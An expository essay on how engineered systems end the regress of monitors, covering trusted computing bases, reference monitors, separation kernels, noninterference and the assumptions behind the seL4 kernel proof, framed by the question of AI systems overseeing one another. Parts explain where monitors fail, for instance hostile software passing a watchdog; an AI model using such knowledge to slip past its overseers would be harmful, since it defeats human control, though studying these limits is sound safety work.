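# Trusted computing bases and watchdogs: how engineered systems stop the regress of monitors, and whether AI self-oversight can do the same

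## Why monitoring must stop somewhere

In engineering, a monitor is a component that observes another component and steps in when it misbehaves. A monitor can fail too, and so can a second monitor added to watch the first. If every monitor needed its own monitor, nobody could ever finish a system. Security and fault-tolerance engineers stop this regress by leaving some component unmonitored. In a secure computer, that component may be the kernel, which is the innermost part of the operating system, or the chip from which the machine starts. In an industrial controller, it may be a timer that resets a stalled processor. The system's safety or security depends on this final layer, and no other part of the running system checks it. AI developers face a version of the same problem when they use one model to oversee another, or ask a model to oversee itself.

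### A car with three layers of monitors

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car design that clearly shows the regress of monitors. Driving software locates the car, recognises other road users and plans a path. A function monitor watches for late or out-of-range data and for driving conditions that the software cannot handle. The design allows for the function monitor failing in any way, so each processor chip also has a controller monitor, which checks the function monitor and the chip's hardware and system software. A vehicle safety layer, on a separate chip with its own sensors and network, checks the controller monitor on the chip that steers the car. This layer can cut that chip's power and pull the car over by itself.

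The extra layers matter when several faults occur in succession. Fu and colleagues work through one sequence in which a sensor fails, and then the function monitor fails before it can report the sensor. The controller monitor detects the broken function monitor and shuts down the driving software alongside it. The vehicle safety layer begins to pull the vehicle over gently, but then fails as well. The controller monitor detects this failure too and sends the brakes a simple command to stop.

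At the top of the stack, the safety argument relies on assumptions that no fourth monitor checks. For their verification, Fu and colleagues assumed that a failed vehicle safety layer falls silent and never sends a wrong command. They also assumed that the power supply and the safety layer's network never fail, that the monitors catch every fault, and that every switch between driving modes succeeds. They considered only combinations of faults that leave some way to stop the car. They state these assumptions openly, and made them partly to keep the model small enough to verify.

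If engineers did add a fourth monitor, it would have its own chip, software and power supply, and each of those could fail. The extra layer might well make accidents rarer, which is a good reason to build it, but the car's safety would still depend on the fourth monitor, which nothing would check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the analogy of Anne, who borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. However long the chain is, the sugar comes from someone at the end who had a bag to lend, and extra borrowers add none. Engineers' confidence in the driving software likewise comes from the monitor above it, and their confidence in that monitor comes from the next one up.

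### Three ways out

A machine has a finite number of components, so its checks cannot form the kind of endless chain that some philosophers accept. If you start at any component in a machine of *n* components and keep moving to one that checks the current one, within *n* steps you will reach either a component that nothing checks or one you have already visited. In philosophy, the first outcome corresponds to foundationalism, which takes some beliefs as basic, and the second to coherentism, which lets beliefs support one another. Engineers have a third option, which is to have people examine a component from outside the running system, before it starts or while it is idle.

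In the self-driving car, the vehicle safety layer and the controller monitor on the steering chip check each other by exchanging challenges and responses. The controller monitor may fail in any way, and the vehicle safety layer can switch it off. But the vehicle safety layer is assumed to fail only by going silent. If it kept answering challenges correctly while steering the car into a wall, that failure would lie outside what Fu and colleagues verified. So even mutual monitoring depends here on a component that the designers assumed would fail in fewer ways than the rest.

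Fu and colleagues also checked the design from outside the running system. They wrote it as a formal model and ran a model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach. After more than ten days of computation, the checker found a deadlock in an early version with 215 million states. Messages about a failed safety sensor had filled the main network, so the controller monitor could not send the command to change the driving mode. The same model had passed every check when the network could hold only one or two messages instead of three. Road tests would have been unlikely to find a fault like that. The final model had over a billion states and satisfied all five safety requirements. This is strong evidence about the logic of the design, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the model and any car built from it.

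A final layer usually combines two of these exits. Nothing monitors it while it runs, but people have examined it beforehand. The US Department of Defense (1985) required this examination in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for rating secure computers that engineers call the Orange Book. Evaluators had to test a system carefully during design and development, and evaluate it again after any change that could affect its protection mechanisms. Examination cannot reveal a part that will break next year, so it works much better for design errors, which are present from the start, than for wear.

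### The trusted computing base

Security engineers call the parts of a system that an examiner needs to examine the trusted computing base, or TCB. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, traces its origin to a 1972 US Air Force study, which proposed a single mechanism to mediate every access to data. Engineers built such mechanisms as small security kernels, but could rarely fit every security-critical function inside, so they added privileged programs outside the kernel. They later called the kernel and these programs together the TCB.

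The Orange Book, which first appeared in 1983 and took its standard form in 1985, defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", whether hardware, firmware or software, that together enforce a security policy. A security policy is a set of rules about who may read or change what. The TCB may be a small kernel or an entire operating system, but it contains everything critical to protection, so the parts left out "need not be trusted to maintain protection". A component therefore belongs to the TCB if its failure could break the policy, even if the designers didn't intend to include it. The Department of Defense advised keeping the TCB as simple as its functions allow, since confidence in it gets harder to justify as the code grows. The department also noted that even a simple TCB depends on correct inputs. If an administrator enters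 the wrong clearance for a user, a flawless TCB will enforce the wrong rule.

A component of a trusted computing base is "trusted" in the sense that the system depends on it, whereas it is "trustworthy" if there is good evidence that it deserves that trust. In *What Must We Trust?* (CircleID, 2015), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gave the standard example of the difference, the compiler, which turns source code into machine code. Everyone who ran a secure system had to trust the compiler, although it was far too big to be trustworthy. The manual page alone for one common compiler runs to about 90,000 words.

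Bellovin went further and doubted whether the TCB is still a usable idea. Networked workstations depended on file servers that nobody had counted as part of the TCB, and attackers have since got into the small computers inside batteries, webcams and disk drives. These examples show that the boundary is hard to draw and that the real TCB tends to be larger than the documented one, but they don't show that systems can do without a TCB. Bellovin did mention work on secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result jointly, as a hint that a system might need no trusted part at all, though with much worse performance.

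### What the designers expected to go wrong

Evidence that a system is trustworthy is always relative to a list of expected problems. A fault model lists the faults a design must withstand, and a threat model lists the attacks. Designers assume that unlisted faults and attacks will not happen.

An example of Rushby's shows how much depends on the list of faults a design must tolerate. The same four redundant computers can be organised in two ways. One survives a single fault of any kind, even a computer that sends different false values to different neighbours, but fails if two computers stop. The other survives three faults, provided that each faulty computer simply stops, but fails if even one sends false values in this way.

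The Orange Book's description of penetration testers is an adequate threat model. The testers may study the full design documentation, including source code and circuit diagrams, but they work under the same constraints as ordinary users. Passing this test is therefore no evidence that a system can resist an attacker who has an administrator's password.

Many designs rely on a safe state, a condition in which the system can do no harm, such as shutdown for a reactor. Rushby describes two ways to program a reactor's protection system, which compares measurements with their limits and shuts the plant down if certain combinations are out of bounds. The obvious program starts with every measurement marked acceptable and flags the bad ones. If it stalls halfway, it may miss a dangerous reading. The safer program starts with every measurement flagged and clears each one only after checking it,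 so the worst result of a stall is an unnecessary shutdown and lost electricity output. An aircraft in flight has no comparable safe state. A self-driving car is somewhere in between. Fu and colleagues assume that it is safe as soon as an emergency stop begins, but in that mode it brakes blindly, possibly in traffic.

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause, such as a power cut, disables both a component and its monitor. The car's function monitor runs on the same chip as the driving software, which lets it diagnose faults quickly but also means that corrupted memory can disable both at once. Fu and colleagues therefore require the controller monitor, which watches the shared hardware, to be more reliable than the function monitor.

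### Accidents and adversaries

Security engineers and fault-tolerance engineers write different lists of what can go wrong. Security engineers assume an intelligent adversary who looks for whatever the designer overlooked, while fault-tolerance engineers assume accidents such as worn parts, electrical noise and programming mistakes. A designer worried about accidents can reasonably leave out a combination of three faults because it is very improbable, but an attacker who learns of the omission will try to produce that combination.

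For this reason, a final layer that satisfies one group may be useless to the other. A security kernel with error-free code may hold off every attack in its threat model, but a cosmic ray can still corrupt the data it works on, and Rushby reports that such transient faults are many times more common than permanent ones. He also argues that a kernel can prevent a system from doing what it should not, but cannot ensure that it does what it should. For example, a kernel that halts leaks no secrets by doing so, but halting a flight-control computer may cause an accident.

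Redundancy protects better against random faults than against attackers. If one of three identical computers that vote on each result has a burnt-out circuit, the other two can outvote it, because circuits mostly burn out independently. But an attacker who finds a bug in their common program can use it against all three. Writing three separate versions of the program helps less than one might hope, because experiments that Rushby cites found that such versions do not fail independently. Timers and similar devices are also better at catching faults than attacks. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation* (2015) describes an example system in which a watchdog circuit sends queries to a microcontroller and opens an emergency switch if an answer is wrong, early or late. A damaged processor would probably fail this test, but hostile software on a healthy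 processor could keep passing it while misusing the machine.

### The regress inside an AI system

AI researchers encountered the regress while studying metareasoning, which is reasoning about one's own reasoning. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, divide an AI system into three levels. The ground level acts in the world, the object level reasons about what the system perceives and selects actions, and the meta-level monitors and controls that reasoning. Their simplest case is a planner that always has a current best plan and could improve it by thinking longer. The meta-level decides whether more thinking is worth the delay. Their diagram has no level above the meta-level.

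The economist Barton Lipman (1991) points out in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* that choosing a procedure for making decisions is itself a decision, which needs its own procedure, and so on upwards. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the same regress for any theory of rational choice that takes the limits of thinking into account. The regress in the car arises because a monitor may break, whereas this one arises because each level of reasoning takes time and needs its own method, even if it never breaks. Choosing which deliberations to carry out is also computationally hard in several basic settings, as Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. In practice, the top level therefore tends to run on a fixed, approximate procedure that the system takes as given.

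*The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (Schmill, Oates and colleagues, 2008) describes a meta-level of this kind, the Meta-Cognitive Loop, which attaches to another AI system, its host. The host supplies expectations about the results of its actions. The loop detects violations, infers a probable cause and recommends a repair, weighing the resources each candidate would use against its chance of working. In one experiment, a learning program found rewards on an eight-by-eight grid until the experimenters changed the rewards. When an expected reward did not arrive, the loop prompted the program to relearn, and the combination outperformed standard learners in a variety of settings. If a repair fails, the loop tries another or requests help from outside the system. The loop depends on its expectations, which come from the designers, the host or the loop's own learning. A wrong expectation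 can lead it to repair a healthy host or overlook a broken one, and there is no higher level to catch the mistake.

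## Reference monitors and separation kernels

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Commercial operating systems could not support this safely because their designers had prepared only for accidents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for a system that could. The panel planned for a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run any program. Teams of testers had tried to break into existing systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson added that a failed attempt would not have shown whether a system was secure. The panel therefore looked for a mechanism simple enough that people could establish in advance that it works.

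### Anderson's three requirements

The reference monitor that Anderson proposed checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. An access matrix shows this list as a table. Each row stands for a subject, which is a user or a program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's privileges for that object, such as "read" or "write".

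Suppose Ana runs a program that opens a payroll file. The program cannot access the disk directly, so it calls the kernel, and the processor switches into a privileged mode reserved for the operating system. The kernel identifies the program as Ana's, finds the cell for Ana and the payroll file, and checks it for the "read" privilege. If the privilege is missing, the kernel returns an error. Otherwise, it can load the file into memory and create a descriptor, a few words of data that record where the file is and that Ana's program may only read it. The hardware then checks each later reference against the descriptor, which is much faster than consulting the table every time.

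Anderson laid down three requirements for such a mechanism:

- No program can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If Ana's program could tamper with the kernel's memory, it could add "write" to Ana's cell, and the kernel would then check each access correctly against a false table. If the printing program could read the disk without a check, Ana could have it print a file she isn't allowed to open. Under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be small and tamper-proof. The mechanism must be small so that people can examine this final layer beforehand. If it were too large, it might still be secure, but nobody could know. Engineers still apply all three requirements, including to programs that check the actions of AI agents.

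Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple form of reference monitor. But programs depended on GCOS for input and output, and most of GCOS ran with the confinement switched off, so many accesses went unchecked. If GCOS itself counted as the reference monitor, the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into GCOS several times, so it could not protect itself from tampering.

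Even a perfect reference monitor relies on things outside it. Anderson assumed that the system has identified each user correctly, that guards and locks protect the equipment, and that the hardware works. The panel also worried that programmers might hide a secret entrance, or trap door, in the operating system while writing it. It recommended that people with security clearances write the critical code in a secure environment, because a check of the finished code might miss something.

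### The Orange Book's evaluation classes

The US Department of Defense's Orange Book turned these ideas into a grading scheme with seven classes. Class D was for systems that failed evaluation. In C1 and C2, users decided who else could open their files. From B1 upwards, the system also attached a security label to each file and enforced label-based rules that users could not override. B2 and B3 required progressively better structure, and A1 was the highest class.

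The lower classes relaxed Anderson's size requirement. When a manufacturer added security to an existing operating system, the trusted computing base covered most of the system, and evaluators could do little more than test it. No set of tests can cover everything such a system might do, so the Department of Defense kept these products in the lower classes. For B3, designers had to remove from the trusted computing base every module that was not critical to protection.

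A1 systems had the same protection features as B3 systems and differed only in the evidence that developers had to supply. Developers wrote a mathematical model of the security policy and proved it consistent. They also wrote a formal specification of the top-level design and showed that it agreed with the model, using formal proof wherever tools for this existed. They used formal methods to search for covert channels, which pass information through something not meant for communication, such as how full a shared disk is. Evaluators accepted no design flaws and only a few correctable implementation flaws. Delivery of the software also needed safeguards, so that customers received an exact copy of the approved version.

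An A1 rating required a formally verified design, but developers could use a careful informal argument to show that their code matched the specification. The Department of Defense expected future rating classes to require proofs about source code and scrutiny of compilers, but considered both beyond the technology of the time.

### Programs that had to break the rules

The obvious way to meet Anderson's requirements was to put all the trusted functions into a security kernel. But Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, observed that such kernels tended to become large, complex and unstructured, which defeated the purpose. Rushby had already traced much of the trouble to the fact that kernels for military use enforced one security policy on the whole system, even though some necessary programs could not work under it.

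The policy's two main rules let a program read only files at or below its own security level and write only to files at or above it. The writing rule exists to stop any hidden code in a program from copying secrets into a file that anyone can open.

Rushby (1981) showed in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* how an ordinary print queue conflicts with these rules. The queue program must read files at every level, so it runs at the highest level. If the queued files were also at the highest level, most users could not check whether their own documents had printed. Designers therefore gave each queued file its owner's level. But then the queue program could not delete lower-level files after printing them, because deleting a file counts as writing to it. To stop old files from piling up, designers made the queue program a "trusted process", which the kernel allows to break the writing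 rule.

KSOS, a security kernel of the period, needed such exemptions for its print queues, backup programs and parts of its network software. Each exemption enlarged the trusted computing base. Worse, Rushby argued, nobody had a theory of what to prove about an exempt program, or of how its properties combined with those of the kernel, so there was no real justification for speaking of "verifying" these systems. The proofs about KSOS mostly concerned its specification, and its developers provided only illustrative proofs about the code.

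The ACCAT Guard, a more extreme case, passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages to the high system went straight through, while a security officer had to read and approve each message going the other way. The Guard ran on KSOS, whose kernel allowed information to flow only upwards. All the downward traffic, which was the dangerous part, therefore went through trusted processes designed to bypass that restriction. Verifying them took far more resources than planned. It is hard to see what the kernel contributed to the security of that traffic.

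Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, objected to trusted processes on similar grounds. They thought it needlessly dangerous to let a subsystem act without restriction, and wanted designers to state a precise policy for each subsystem and verify that it complies.

### The separation kernel

Rushby's remedy starts from a system in which each user has a private machine, connected by one cable to a file server. A user with a low clearance cannot read secrets from another user's machine, because no cable joins the two machines. The file server is the only component anyone has to trust, and it runs a single program with a single job. A printing service can also have its own machine and its own requirements, such as putting the right classification on each cover page and never mixing two documents.

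An encryption device for a computer network shows the benefit more clearly. Its "red" side receives readable messages from a host computer, and its "black" side sends them out to the network. Message bodies pass through an encryption unit between the two sides, but headers take a bypass because they must stay readable for the network to deliver the messages. The red software is too big to verify, and a fault in it might send whole messages through the bypass, so the designers put a small program there, the censor, which lets through only data that looks like a legitimate header. If the four components sit in separate boxes with only the intended cables between them, the censor is the only software that must be correct to keep messages secret. Faulty red software could still disguise a little data as headers, but the censor can reduce the leak to an acceptable rate.

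Separate boxes are expensive, so Rushby proposed running all the components on one processor under what he called a separation kernel. Its design has three elements:

1. The kernel divides the machine into partitions, and each component runs in its own.
2. The designer declares which partitions may send information to which others, and the kernel provides those channels and no more.
3. Each partition must behave exactly as it would on a private machine connected to the others by cables.

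Rules about secret files and message headers belong in the file server and the censor. The kernel contains no such rules, so neither component needs an exemption from it.

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British government laboratory, had built a kernel of this kind for a small PDP-11 computer. It took up only about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Each partition had a fixed area of memory and permanent control of its own devices. The designers banned direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor's memory protection, and used special hardware to recover the lost speed. They also left out scheduling. A partition ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor, so a faulty one could keep all the others from running. Rushby regarded that as a matter of reliability, not security.

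To verify such a kernel, Rushby compared each partition's view of the real machine with an imaginary private machine. Call two partitions RED and BLACK, and let Φ_RED(*s*) be the part of the machine's state *s* that belongs to RED's view. When the kernel carries out an operation *op* for RED, two equations must hold:

Φ_RED(*op*(*s*)) = *op*_RED(Φ_RED(*s*))

Φ_BLACK(*op*(*s*)) = Φ_BLACK(*s*)

The first equation means that the operation has the same effect on RED's view as some operation *op*_RED would have on RED's private machine. The second means that BLACK's view does not change. Four more conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. Other partitions' devices may not change RED's view. RED's own devices may change it, but only in ways that depend on that view and on the devices' own activity. RED's outputs and the choice of RED's next operation must depend only on RED's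 view.

These conditions allow a harmless operation that earlier methods rejected. When RED hands the processor to BLACK, the kernel has to save RED's registers and load BLACK's. A common verification technique labelled each variable with its owner and rejected any operation for RED that touched BLACK's variables, including this switch. Rushby's equations concern the resulting values, so the switch satisfies them.

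The equations describe complete isolation, but real systems need channels. Rushby suggested cutting each channel on paper. If RED and BLACK communicate through a shared memory location, the verifier replaces it with two separate locations, one for each, and proves that the partitions are now isolated. Rushby argued that the removed channel must then have been the only one. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), he reported that other researchers had found a subtle flaw in this argument. The method for proving complete isolation had survived close scrutiny with only minor corrections.

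### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer defined security in a way that does not depend on any particular kernel. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can observe. The definition covers covert channels as well as official ones, provided the mathematical model includes everything the second group can observe.

Rushby expresses this as a test on sequences of actions. A system starts in state *s*₀ and performs a sequence of actions α. Then some partition performs one more action, *a*, and receives an output. Let dom(*a*) be the partition that performs *a*. Let purge(α, *u*) be the sequence α after deleting every action by a partition that may not influence partition *u*. The system is secure if, for every α and every *a*,

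output(run(*s*₀, α), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(α, dom(*a*))), *a*)

where run(*s*₀, α) is the state that the system reaches after α. In words, the partition gets the same reply whether or not the forbidden actions took place.

Suppose a system has two partitions, Low and High, and High holds secrets. Low may send messages to High through a mailbox that holds one message, and no information may flow back. The kernel refuses a new message while the mailbox is full. Low sends "7", High reads it, and Low then sends "9". Applying the formula to Low's second message means deleting High's read from the history and comparing the replies Low gets with and without it.

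| Actions before Low sends "9" | Reply if a full mailbox refuses messages | Reply if a new message replaces the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Low sends "7", High reads it | Accepted | Accepted |
| Low sends "7" (High's read deleted) | Refused | Accepted |

In the refusing design, the replies differ, so the system is insecure. A malicious program in High could pass secrets to Low one bit at a time by reading or not reading its mail. A diagram of the system would still show a single arrow from Low to High. Replacing old messages closes this leak, but High may miss some of them. The test for High's outputs is easier because both partitions may influence High, so there is nothing to delete.

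Verifiers cannot try every possible sequence, so they use what Goguen and Meseguer called an unwinding theorem, which reduces the problem to single steps. The verifier defines when two states count as equivalent for a given partition. Three conditions guarantee security: equivalent states give that partition the same outputs, any action leaves equivalent states equivalent, and an action by a partition that may not influence the given one leads to a state equivalent to the one before. The refusing mailbox cannot meet all three. The third condition requires High's read to leave the state equivalent for Low, but the first rules this out because Low gets different replies before and after the read.

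The encryption device needs a more complicated definition, because red may influence black only through the encryption unit or the bypass. The formula above would delete all of red's actions when testing black, and so would forbid even properly encrypted messages. In the 1980s, Haigh and Young avoided this by keeping an action by red if later actions by an authorised intermediary could pass its effects on to black. Goguen and Meseguer had earlier proposed a different solution, which was wrong. Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was also incorrect, and used a computer to check the proof of a replacement.

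These mistakes matter for a final layer, because a flawless proof of the wrong property gives false confidence. Even now, developers who claim "noninterference" may have proved different properties. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues examined eleven verified systems and variants in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* and found four kinds of specification under that name. Some prevent one process from inferring what another has done. Others protect the contents of a process's memory but may reveal, for example, that it has requested more memory. The seL4 kernel has a proof of the second kind. All the systems were single-threaded, and Nelson and colleagues describe the extension to concurrent systems as a challenge.

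### MILS

Rushby's 1984 design put the separation mechanism at the bottom of a three-layer structure. Engineers later developed the approach as MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security). In a MILS system, the kernel only separates partitions and controls the channels between them. Small monitors in some partitions enforce the security policy, and large, untrusted applications run in the rest.

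The ACCAT Guard could be built quite differently on such a system, with High, Low and Review partitions and channels from Low to High, from High to Review, and from Review to Low. The kernel would provide no channel from High to Low. Review would hold each message until the security officer approved it, and then release exactly that message. This requirement is concrete enough to write down and verify. The program in Review would not need permission to break any of the kernel's rules.

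This arrangement helps each monitor meet Anderson's requirements. Messages from High to Low must pass through Review because there is no other route, and High cannot tamper with Review because the kernel keeps their memory separate. Review can be small because it has only one job. The same kernel can support other monitors, such as a censor or a file server, without changing the kernel's proof. But the designers still have to check each channel for leaks in the wrong direction, like the one in the mailbox.

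### Aircraft and government certification

Aircraft manufacturers use a similar design, the partitioning kernel, to run several functions on one processor, even when some are far more critical to safety than others. Without partitions, a bug in a minor program could overwrite the data of a vital one, so every program would need the same scrutiny as the most critical one. The partitioning kernel must also share out processor time reliably, so unlike the British kernel, it cannot rely on programs to give up the processor voluntarily.

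The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to make separation kernels a certified category of product. In 2007 it published a protection profile, a list of requirements for one type of product under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that succeeded the Orange Book. The profile required kernels that would face the most hostile threats to protect memory, processors and devices from unauthorised access, isolate partitions, control every flow between them and keep audit records. In September 2008, INTEGRITY-178B, a Green Hills Software operating system that aircraft makers also use, became the first product to pass. At least one competitor was undergoing certification a year later.

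In 2011 the agency withdrew the profile and stopped certifying individual operating systems against it. It explained that conforming to the profile did not by itself give enough confidence that a larger system containing the product would protect national security information. This doesn't imply that the certified kernel was faulty. Buyers need to know whether the whole system is secure, and certifying the kernel settles only part of that question. Developers have continued to verify separation kernels, including Muen, an open-source kernel for ordinary PC processors.

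### Whether the trust has only moved

The withdrawal supports an objection that Rushby anticipated in 1981. A small kernel may be easy to verify only because the difficult work has moved into the components above it. Those components also depend on one another. For example, a print server needs special services from the file server, such as deleting other users' queued files, and both rely on a login service to identify users. A sceptic could say that verifying these components together is as hard as verifying a large kernel.

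Rushby replied that a conventional system contains the same functions and interactions, but they are less visible. In a separated system, the designer can state exactly which requests the print server may make and study their consequences, which is much better than a general exemption from the writing rule. The reply is convincing as a comparison between the two designs, but it doesn't show that the remaining work is small, and Rushby didn't claim that it was.

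Separation also limits the damage when a trusted component fails, because each component is trusted with less. A print program with a general exemption could copy a top-secret document into a public file. A print server that can only fetch and delete queued files cannot do that unless the file server also fails. The print server could still destroy documents, or leak a little information through the timing of its deletions.

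The configuration, which tells the kernel which channels to provide, is a harder case. With 20 partitions there are 380 possible one-way channels, and someone must decide about each. If an engineer mistakenly adds one from High to Low, even a perfect kernel will carry secrets along it. The proof about seL4 also takes the configured channels as given. But a configuration is much easier to check than a program. A simple search can list every route from High to Low and confirm that each one passes through Review. The search cannot show whether Review makes the right decisions, or whether the engineers should have allowed any route from High to Low.

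## The proof of the seL4 kernel and what it assumes

A separation kernel protects its partitions only if its code correctly implements its design. Earlier efforts, such as KSOS and the Orange Book's A1 class, mostly did not extend to proofs about the code. In July 2009, researchers at the Australian institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales finished a machine-checked proof about the C code of seL4, a complete general-purpose kernel. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) said they believed this was the first such proof.

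seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it leaves out everything that could run as an ordinary program, including file systems, networking and nearly all device drivers. It manages threads (the running programs), protects memory and passes messages. To use any object, a program must hold a capability, a token that the kernel stores and that specifies one object and what the holder may do with it. The small size made a proof affordable. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that the work of verification grows with the square of the specification's size.

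### From specification to code

Functional correctness means that the code never behaves in a way that its specification does not allow. Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail:

1. The abstract specification gives the effect of every call that a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel achieves it.
2. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it as a prototype in the language Haskell, tried it on simulated hardware, and translated it automatically for Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that checked their proofs.
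3. The C code is the kernel itself, which programmers wrote by hand for speed.

The scheduler, which decides what runs next, is described differently at each level. In the abstract specification, it picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches one queue per priority, from highest to lowest, and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers. Suppose that threads A and B are both ready and A has the higher priority. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick A, B or the idle thread, and the C code picks A. A detailed description "refines" an abstract one when the abstract one allows everything the detailed one does.

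To prove refinement for the whole kernel, the team defined a relation *R*(*s*, σ). It holds when *s*, a state of the detailed description, correctly represents σ, a state of the abstract one. For the scheduler, this requires among other things that both states agree on which threads are ready. The team then proved the following for every possible step:

if *R*(*s*, σ) and *s* → *s*′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and *R*(*s*′, σ′)

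Whenever the detailed kernel takes a step, the abstract kernel can take a matching one, and the two still correspond afterwards. If they correspond at the start, they correspond after any number of steps. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract one. In the model, user programs may change their own memory in any way, so the theorem covers both buggy and malicious programs.

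Most of the team's work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel call. One invariant is that the scheduler's queues match what the kernel records about each thread. When a program changes a thread's priority, the C code must take the thread out of its old queue, put it in the new one and record the new priority. If a programmer forgot the first step, the thread would be in two queues and the proof would fail. A stray pointer anywhere else in the kernel could corrupt a queue too, so the team had to show that every other operation leaves the queues intact.

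The team also designed the kernel to be easy to reason about. It runs with interrupts mostly switched off and checks for them at a few chosen points, so almost every call runs without interruption. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, every call finishes, and no malformed request can subvert it.

### What the proof cost and what it found

The 2009 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, and the proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of C. Designing and coding the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to need only 6 person-years of proof. For comparison, they cited an industry rule of thumb by which a high-grade Common Criteria certificate for seL4 would cost $87 million.

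Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but quite a few could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware reported "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF, but one line of C tested for zero. The first 16 defects were found through ordinary use, not a systematic search, so the figures do not show how many defects thorough testing would have found. Work on the specifications had already led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them because of bugs.

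The effort needed to change a verified kernel varies widely. Adding a call that combined several existing ones took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. Adding a new kind of single-use capability affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke many invariants and required about a person-year of new proof work.

AI has since made proofs much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of proof about the software behind the Signal messaging protocol. Those proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which people still have to trust. That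 is about three times the length of seL4's C code.

### What the later proofs add

A kernel could correctly implement a specification that lets any program overwrite any other program's memory. A proof of functional correctness would not reveal this problem, so the researchers also proved security properties of the specification.

The integrity proof shows that no program can change data without authorisation. Integrity restricts what may happen in any single run of the system. The specification allows every run of the C code, so the result carries over from the specification to the code.

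Confidentiality, the property that no program can learn another's information without authorisation, is harder to prove because it is a form of noninterference, which compares two runs of the system. Refinement alone does not preserve it. If the specification lets the scheduler pick either A or B, a kernel could choose according to a secret and still comply, so the researchers had to remove such choices. Their original confidentiality proof covered 8,830 lines of C and relied on a fixed timetable, compiled into the kernel, that gave each security domain its turns on the processor. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, has since verified a version that can load timetables and switch between them while the system runs.

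A third security proof concerns availability, which means that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. Unusually, the seL4 kernel keeps no memory pool of its own. A program that creates a thread or communication channel must supply the memory from its own share, so it cannot use up memory that belongs to other programs.

In 2009, the team had to assume that the compiler translated the C code correctly, but on some processors automatic tools now prove that the compiled binary does what the C code does. Another proof shows that the program that sets up a system at start-up hands out capabilities that match the designer's written configuration.

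### The assumptions one by one

*What the Proofs Assume*, published by the seL4 project, lists everything that remains unproved in seL4. Two of the items are code. About 340 lines of Arm assembly handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware. About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into its starting state, and the theorem applies only after they have done so correctly. People have reviewed both by hand, and the project also tests much of the assembly. The researchers once verified the design of an earlier version of the boot code, so the gap is due more to limited resources than to any difficulty in principle.

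The proofs also assume that the processor works as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. Nothing in the project can check this, so users depend on the manufacturer. Arm and RISC-V processors now have formal descriptions of their instructions, but Heiser points out that a particular chip is not guaranteed to follow them.

Processors keep copies of recently used data and address translations in small, fast memories called caches, and the kernel must clear or update these at the right times. The proofs assume that the kernel does this correctly and that clearing or updating the caches has no other effect on the kernel. These assumptions are checked by testing and manual review, not proved.

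The proof also makes an assumption about virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations and so keeps programs out of one another's memory. The researchers proved that the kernel manages these translations correctly for user programs. The kernel's own reads and writes are translated too, but the proof treats them as if they were not. The researchers worked out the conditions under which this simplification is safe and proved that the kernel meets them. Isabelle did not check that they had found every such condition, and the project acknowledges that human judgement is the only check on whether the set is complete.

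Some devices, including many network cards, use direct memory access and could overwrite the kernel. Builders of seL4 systems must leave these devices out or verify their drivers. They can also use hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes that hardware into account. Drivers are getting easier to verify. At the 2026 seL4 summit, a speaker from the company Galois reported verifying an existing network driver written in C, along with a model of the device that the team reconstructed from its datasheet.

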